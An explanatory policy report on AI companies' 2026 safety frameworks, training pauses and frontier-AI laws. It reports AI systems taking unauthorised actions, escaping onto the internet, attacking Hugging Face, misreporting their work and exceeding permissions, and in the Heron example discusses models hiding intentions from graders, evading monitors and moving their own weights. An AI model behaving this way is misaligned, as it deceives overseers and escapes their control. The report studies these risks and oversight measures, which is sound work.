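In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%.

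Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, set capability thresholds for pausing development, or search systematically for unknown risks. The ratings predate Anthropic's rewrite and measure what companies wrote, not what they did. A company with a vague framework may still act carefully, as Anthropic argues it does. But the low scores mean that readers of these documents can seldom predict when a company will stop.

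### What the companies held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both repeatedly held back work since the summer.

| When | Company | What it held back | How long | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Work on Astra below a new security standard | Until each job complied | Possibly Critical hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI | Training of models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack and Astra |
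| Summer | Anthropic | Some training, and new product features | Several weeks for the training | Unauthorised actions by Claude |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its strongest models | 11 days | A model got onto the internet |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | It dropped the release | Deception and exceeding its permissions |
| November | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard |
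| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Filters below its own standard |

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest case of a framework affecting development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights, but let compliant work continue. It stressed that the assessment was preliminary. If Astra was already Critical, the framework called for halting all development until OpenAI had a suitable standard.

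In September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and began releasing it with restrictions. OpenAI may have kept to its rule, if its new requirements amounted to the missing standard. But OpenAI itself judged whether they did, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the thresholds.

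The other August pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. The September pause was shorter but covered more work. According to IT之家, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training reached the internet.

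Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

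Holding back a finished model is costly, and OpenAI deserves credit for announcing the reason. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described this as a normal business decision, because users would not have liked the model. Few customers want an assistant that misreports its work. OpenAI also plans to train later models from the same base, so it kept most of its investment. The decision shows that OpenAI acts on bad test results when the problems they reveal also make the product worse. It is weaker evidence of how the company would handle a model that its safety staff distrusted but customers loved.

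Anthropic did more over the summer than pause training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before going back. These criteria are sensible because they tie the end of the disruption to results rather than a date. Axios also observed that neither company was stopping development altogether.

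### From promises to safety cases

In September, OpenAI published guidelines for making safety cases part of training. Under this approach, a developer has to give evidence that a training run is safe before it goes ahead, and having found no problems is not sufficient evidence.

Suppose the developer of Heron wants to begin a long run of reinforcement learning, and the developer's main claim is that the run will not cause serious harm outside the company. It could argue that Heron is unlikely to attack anything, could not reach a target if it tried, and would set off an alarm in time for someone to stop it. Each argument needs its own evidence. For the first, staff could show that they had removed tasks that reward cheating. For the second, they could report how other strong models had failed to break out of the same computers. For the third, they could report how quickly the monitoring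 system caught planted misbehaviour.

A reviewer should look for anything that could defeat several of these arguments at once. For example, if automated graders can read Heron's reasoning and reward it for looking harmless, Heron may learn to hide its intentions, which would make both the alignment tests and the alarm less reliable. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines keep step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders for this reason. The guidelines also recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do, limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training must stop, and alerts that automatically pause a run.

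OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not use of the model inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, which was slowing its releases. Its safety reviews may go to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, but both are internal bodies. Unless OpenAI publishes the cases or shows them to outsiders, nobody else can tell whether a weak case would stop a training run.

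### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific security incident or concern prompted the delay. The delay is therefore stronger evidence of restraint than a pause after an accident, when a company may have little choice.

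Anthropic has described how it is using the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also checking whether significant new training methods would make models harder to monitor before adopting them. This partly answers the concern that the delay would be wasted. But the numbers of staff and fixes measure effort, and Anthropic has not shown how much harder its models' weights are to steal.

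The announcement also covered models that Anthropic had already trained. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable ones. Anthropic had separately limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in the months before, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

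Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop its successors, which Johnson describes as an experiment. The aim is to stop a flawed model from shaping the next one before anyone has examined it. Until October, one of Anthropic's published goals allowed a senior official to approve temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit was complete, and Anthropic said the official usually would. A fixed wait is a clear improvement for research use if staff finish the audit in that time. But some problems take longer to appear. For example, OpenAI's agents first tried to reach the internet on 8 May and succeeded 18 days later.

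Losing six weeks also makes little difference to the overall pace. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company worked at that speed for 46 weeks and made no progress during the other six, it would still advance about 77% more in a year than at its old speed.

The cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. Amodei called the six-week delay a significant concession, but the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced it, 11 days after they began trading. A one-day rise can have many causes, but this one suggests that investors did not regard the delay as a disaster, which weakens the claim that investors will not tolerate caution.

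### What embedded evaluators have seen

Outsiders can trust a promise to wait only if someone can check it. Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", who would report incidents and assess how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed on its own to having such evaluators, and has since brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

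The access has already produced information that the public would otherwise lack. METR used internal data and interviews with Anthropic's staff to estimate that development had doubled in speed. This is a clear improvement on METR's October review of the Risk Report, which relied on a document that Anthropic had written.

However, thezvi thinks companies have not fully kept the promise of employee-like access, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI's assessors reportedly cannot read internal Slack messages, which an employee could read. This matters particularly for pauses, since staff messages are where an evaluator would learn that a team had kept working or that managers had overruled a warning.

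The funding and independence of evaluators are also unsettled. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promised a proposal by 15 December on who should pay evaluators, what they should see and how to protect their independence. Within the limits of their agreements, evaluators can currently tell the public that a company has broken a promise, but they cannot stop a training run.

### Do the commitments bind?

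A commitment binds a company if it makes the company do something it would otherwise have avoided. Few of the pauses in 2026 meet that description. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days in September because a model had escaped, but no published threshold required it to. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception and overstepping, neither of which is among the three abilities that have thresholds in its framework. Anthropic's policy allowed it to pause in November but, as far as its public explanation shows, did not require it to. Its leaders chose a higher standard and could later lower it.

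The August restrictions on Astra come closest to a binding rule. OpenAI had described the Critical threshold more than a year earlier, its tests suggested that a model might have crossed it, and many researchers then had to wait. Without the framework, OpenAI might have run the same tests, but ignoring the results would have been easier. However, OpenAI still controlled the tests, the standard and how that standard was rewritten.

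The evidence therefore favours the less reassuring reading, that the companies chose well on these occasions. Their pauses still show that a leading developer can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks, and each one makes it harder for a competitor to claim that another is impossible. But Anthropic dropped its firmest promise before it had to decide whether to keep it, and the companies have mostly paused when they had just suffered an embarrassing incident or had a reasonably strong market position. Nobody has yet seen one of them wait for months while a rival overtook it.

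With a shared standard, restraint would depend less on who runs each company. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. If they also control that body, it may have the same weakness as their own frameworks, but a single company could no longer quietly rewrite the rules.

An earlier test will come in January, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. That promise would be much easier to check if Anthropic published its criteria before the decision and let METR report whether the company had met them.

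## What governments require, and what they can enforce

Anthropic was not legally required to delay its next model, and it could legally end the delay early. Governments have turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties, mostly to write plans and report problems. The European Union (EU) and California have rules in force for the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed a frontier-safety bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal draft appeared in June 2026.

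Congress has not passed a comparable law. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Trahan has since begun rewriting it, so the requirements in the July text may change.

### Which developers the rules cover

Officials cannot easily measure how dangerous a model is, so they start with the amount of computation used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and applies most of its requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

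The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, also starts at 10²⁶ and adds two higher tiers. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

A fixed computing threshold covers fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched in 16 months by one that takes 0.75 × 10²⁶, which would fall outside the FRONTIER Act. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes combining the EU's lower figure with a test of revenue or spending, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

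| Duty | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights | "Adequate" protection; signatories of the Code name the attackers they plan for | Publish and follow a plan | Publish and follow a plan that meets federal minimums |
| Assess internal use | Purely internal use is mostly exempt | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Summary to the Commerce Department, normally every three months |
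| Report incidents | Two to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Submit to audit | Outside evaluators in most cases under the Code; the Commission can run its own evaluation | None | Yearly audit; assessment at least every six months for the largest |
| Stop on order | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None | Commerce secretary can suspend development or use |
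| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying a stop order |

The EU can fine a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million. A single violation of the FRONTIER Act's ordinary duties would have to continue for 600 days to cost the company as much, and California could fine it at most $1 million for one violation.

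### Plans for protecting the weights

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter asks each signatory to set a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. A company that does not expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service could therefore aim for something close to RAND's SL3.

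The Code is one of the few rules that put people and models in the same category. It treats a model that sabotages its developer or copies itself out of the developer's systems as an insider threat. Its measures include background checks on staff who could access unreleased weights, and sandboxes around the models.

The Code also exempts a model from these security measures if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3 may therefore have exempted some closed models. The exemption is reasonable where a thief could download something better, but a closed model that is weaker overall can still be more dangerous in biology than the downloadable one.

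California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, but it does not specify how strong the protection must be. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for such frameworks. Those officials could borrow from RAND's SL3 controls, which would give auditors a standard to check against. Anthropic's proposal would scale security to the damage a theft could do, require regular test break-ins, and create channels for reporting distillation to the government and other developers.

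### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act mainly regulates models that a company puts on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used for purely internal processes if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research may therefore fall outside the rules during the period when outsiders know least about the model.

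California covers this case better. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The FRONTIER Act would require similar confidential summaries to go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

Quarterly summaries can show officials how a company's practices are changing, but officials need prompt incident reports to learn of an emergency. OpenAI's agents first tried to break out on 8 May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face nine weeks later. If OpenAI had sent a quarterly summary in early May, the next one would have been due in August, after the attack.

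### When an incident must be reported

Signatories of the EU's Code have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself to an outside system. They have ten days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

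California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or exfiltration, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

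The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same list but drops the condition about death or injury. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the Act's four triggers therefore require no harm, and interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. The bill does not define the phrase, so officials or courts would have to decide what it covers. If the post's interpretation is right, OpenAI might have had to report its agents' unauthorised internet access in May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

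Another bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would also require reports of near misses that only luck or someone else's actions kept from becoming serious. For example, the volunteer maintainer prevented harm by refusing a Mythos 5 agent's code. A similar case at a developer could be reportable if the harm would have seriously threatened public safety or national security. Near misses are worth reporting because the next target may be less careful, but officials would have to sort through many more reports.

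### Heron's weights are copied, but nobody is hurt

Suppose the developer of Heron learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026 that someone has copied the model's weights from its systems. The developer is a large Californian company that sells Heron in Europe and has signed the EU's Code. It has no evidence that anyone has used the copy.

| Who might need to know | Latest time for a report | Is there a duty? |
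|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 12 December | Yes, under the Code |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | None | No, because nobody has died or been injured |
| New York State | None | No, because the RAISE Act has not taken effect |
| US Commerce Department | 9 a.m. on 10 December under the FRONTIER Act; 22 December under Anthropic's proposal | No, because neither is law |
| Likely victims and other developers | None | No duty under these AI rules |

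The EU would therefore be told of a theft in California, while these rules would give the American government no right to be told. General laws on data breaches or stock-market disclosure might require other reports, and a company operating in Illinois would also have to check SB 315. If the company had not signed the Code, its duty to report would be less certain even in Europe, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or disrupted infrastructure. The company could argue that a theft that caused no harm does not qualify.

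In California, the answer changes if Heron moved its own weights. If it deceived its monitors to do so, that could count as a critical safety incident even if no one was injured, and the company would have until 22 December to report it. But the company may not know for weeks whether a person or the model was responsible. A reporting duty that depends on who or what moved the weights is poorly suited to this kind of emergency, and the FRONTIER Act's simpler rule is better.

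Even under that rule, the Under Secretary would have to keep the report confidential and share it only with officials who need it, so a hospital or a power company would not automatically be warned. Someone in government would have to judge which organisations were at risk and how much to tell them, and 72 hours may already have passed.

### Who checks the company's work

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to find out whether it had followed its own framework. That is useful, but a company can easily follow a framework that commits it to little, and SaferAI's ratings suggest that many frameworks do. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough.

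IVOs would need a federal licence and could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including those for internal use. They would report at least twice a year. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Although the developer would pay the IVO's fees, the risk of losing its licence would give the IVO a good reason to look for faults.

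Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $10 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so on a simple reading its safeguards would be acceptable. The bill would work better with a limit on the risk itself, because optimistic forecasts of benefits could otherwise justify almost any risk.

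Developers may also look for the most lenient IVO. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign the best ones to companies, with money from a common fund. Random assignment would remove much of a company's ability to choose a lenient evaluator, and the FRONTIER Act would be stronger if it included this.

### Orders to stop

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. But a company could withdraw the model from Europe and continue training it elsewhere.

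The FRONTIER Act's stop power would extend to training and internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days and a final order that lasts up to 90, which the Commerce secretary could renew only after a new finding. Both orders require an "imminent catastrophic risk". The company could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The company could then go to court. An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

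The non-profit Fathom (2026), which developed the idea of IVOs and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. This criticism is persuasive because, under the July text, the secretary would have no emergency power to act if an IVO found a serious danger that was not yet imminent. Dangers from AI may also become imminent within hours, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

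The American government has already restricted access to models without using such a procedure. According to Business Standard, the Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to let only US citizens use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff include many foreigners, so the order amounted to switching the models off. After negotiations, the department lifted the restriction on Fable 5, but as of July only selected partners could use Mythos 5. The newspaper's columnist suspected that the administration might have been pressuring Anthropic over its limits on military use.

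That suspicion is a good argument for a written procedure with deadlines and judges. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might avoid that procedure by giving a different reason, such as export control.

A competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give similar authority to the Homeland Security Department and require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow down or shut off their models (Rep. Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The two bills would complement each other if Congress decided which department gives the order. Neither would make it possible to retrieve Heron's stolen weights or a published model.

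### Voluntary arrangements in Washington and with China

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to powerful models. R&D World reports that this access can begin up to 30 days before a company releases a model to other trusted partners, and that a classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. A model that was dangerous only in biology might not qualify. The access also comes late for risks that arise while a company uses a model internally. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, the government could have had access from 8 March, when Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for 12 days.

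Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further by requiring tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated research as well as hacking. Officials can still learn how to test models from a voluntary scheme, and most leading developers have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But the scheme gives the government no right to see a model if its developer refuses.

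On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

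The White House also announced a channel with China for AI incidents that month, which Amodei calls a hotline. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, the channel could help the two governments establish whether the attack was deliberate. But American officials can only pass on warnings they receive, and companies are not required to warn them. Mandatory reporting in the US would make the hotline much more useful.

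China may also restrict its own developers. Business Standard cites reports that China's commerce ministry met technology companies to discuss limits on exporting their best models. If such limits covered published weights, they would slow the spread of dangerous abilities in a way that no American stop order can.

### What Amodei's five principles would add

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, gives the details.

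First, developers would assess risks when they begin training a frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before release. This would close the gap in the EU's treatment of internal models. Developers would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, so potential victims would learn more than from the confidential reports in the FRONTIER Act.

Second, a government agency or an approved outsider would test and audit models, and officials could block the release, training or internal use of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could act even if the danger was not imminent, which addresses Fathom's criticism. Third, companies would be required to admit embedded evaluators, a promise they have only partly kept.

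The fourth principle, the most novel, would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and officials could extend the wait. Anthropic's own trial period is 14 days. R&D World cites one tracker's estimate that the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, so a developer might release its next model before the wait on the current one ended. The rule would therefore slow automated research considerably, though developers could keep using older models. To enforce it, officials would need access to developers' internal records, since outsiders cannot see which model wrote a piece of research code.

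Finally, officials could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safety and security. The law would then set the standard that company frameworks set now, so a developer could no longer lower it to keep up with a rival. But someone would have to write that standard, and Anthropic has already found it difficult to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold for automated research.

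Some critics want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would avoid relying on safeguards that may fail, but officials would still need tests to identify such a system before it existed. That would require most of the inspection powers Amodei proposes.

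### Can regulators be trusted with these powers?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei thinks hard about how to control AI but not at all about the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Le Pogam thinks the regulator would be a single point of failure. The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic gives this objection some weight. So does turnover at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Transformer reports that its head resigned after three months.

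One partial answer, from Anthropic's June framework, is to let officials act only on specified failures, such as a missing report or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk, and perhaps to make them ask a court to impose the remedy. This makes political abuse harder, but officials could not act on a danger the evaluators missed. The best compromise seems to be another of Anthropic's options, emergency orders that expire unless a judge upholds them. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show that government staff can do competent technical work if they have access to the model.

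Le Pogam also argues that companies with large legal teams will write rules that keep newcomers out. The high thresholds reduce this risk, since a start-up that uses someone else's model would have few duties under the FRONTIER Act. A new company that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents, but would not need an IVO until it reached the highest tier. Equal waiting periods could still favour the leader, because they would delay every company and keep the leader ahead. Favouring the leader is a smaller problem than an unsafe model, but it is a reason not to let the leading companies design the standards alone.

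### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office says this provision is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Transformer notes a flaw, which is that state laws would lose their force before the federal system started. Large developers would have a year after the act passed to publish a framework, so the country could have less regulation during that year than before.

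Technology companies want one national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the trade group's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a better argument from the group's head, Matt Schruers, who said at a debate in December that states may define the same product differently. Differing definitions are a real burden for small firms, but much less of one for the handful of developers that each spend billions.

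At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His own frontier-safety bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Amodei thinks that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Trahan now takes a similar view of state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that under her summary of 19 November, more protective state laws would stand. A federal minimum is the better choice while regulators are still learning, since a state can correct an omission before Congress does. Courts would still have to decide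 which of two laws is more protective when, for example, one sets a shorter deadline and the other covers more incidents.

### Whether voluntary rules are enough

Voluntary rules can change faster than laws, and the companies' pauses in 2026 went further than most legislation requires. But companies can drop voluntary rules as quickly as they adopt them. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

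Mandatory rules can produce empty paperwork too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. Auditors with access to staff and systems would make gaming harder, because they could compare the report with what people inside the company know. A duty to report stolen weights would be a good first step for Congress, because it is much harder to satisfy with vague language than a duty to assess risk.

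The prospects for federal legislation improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. The full text was still unpublished at the end of November, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.
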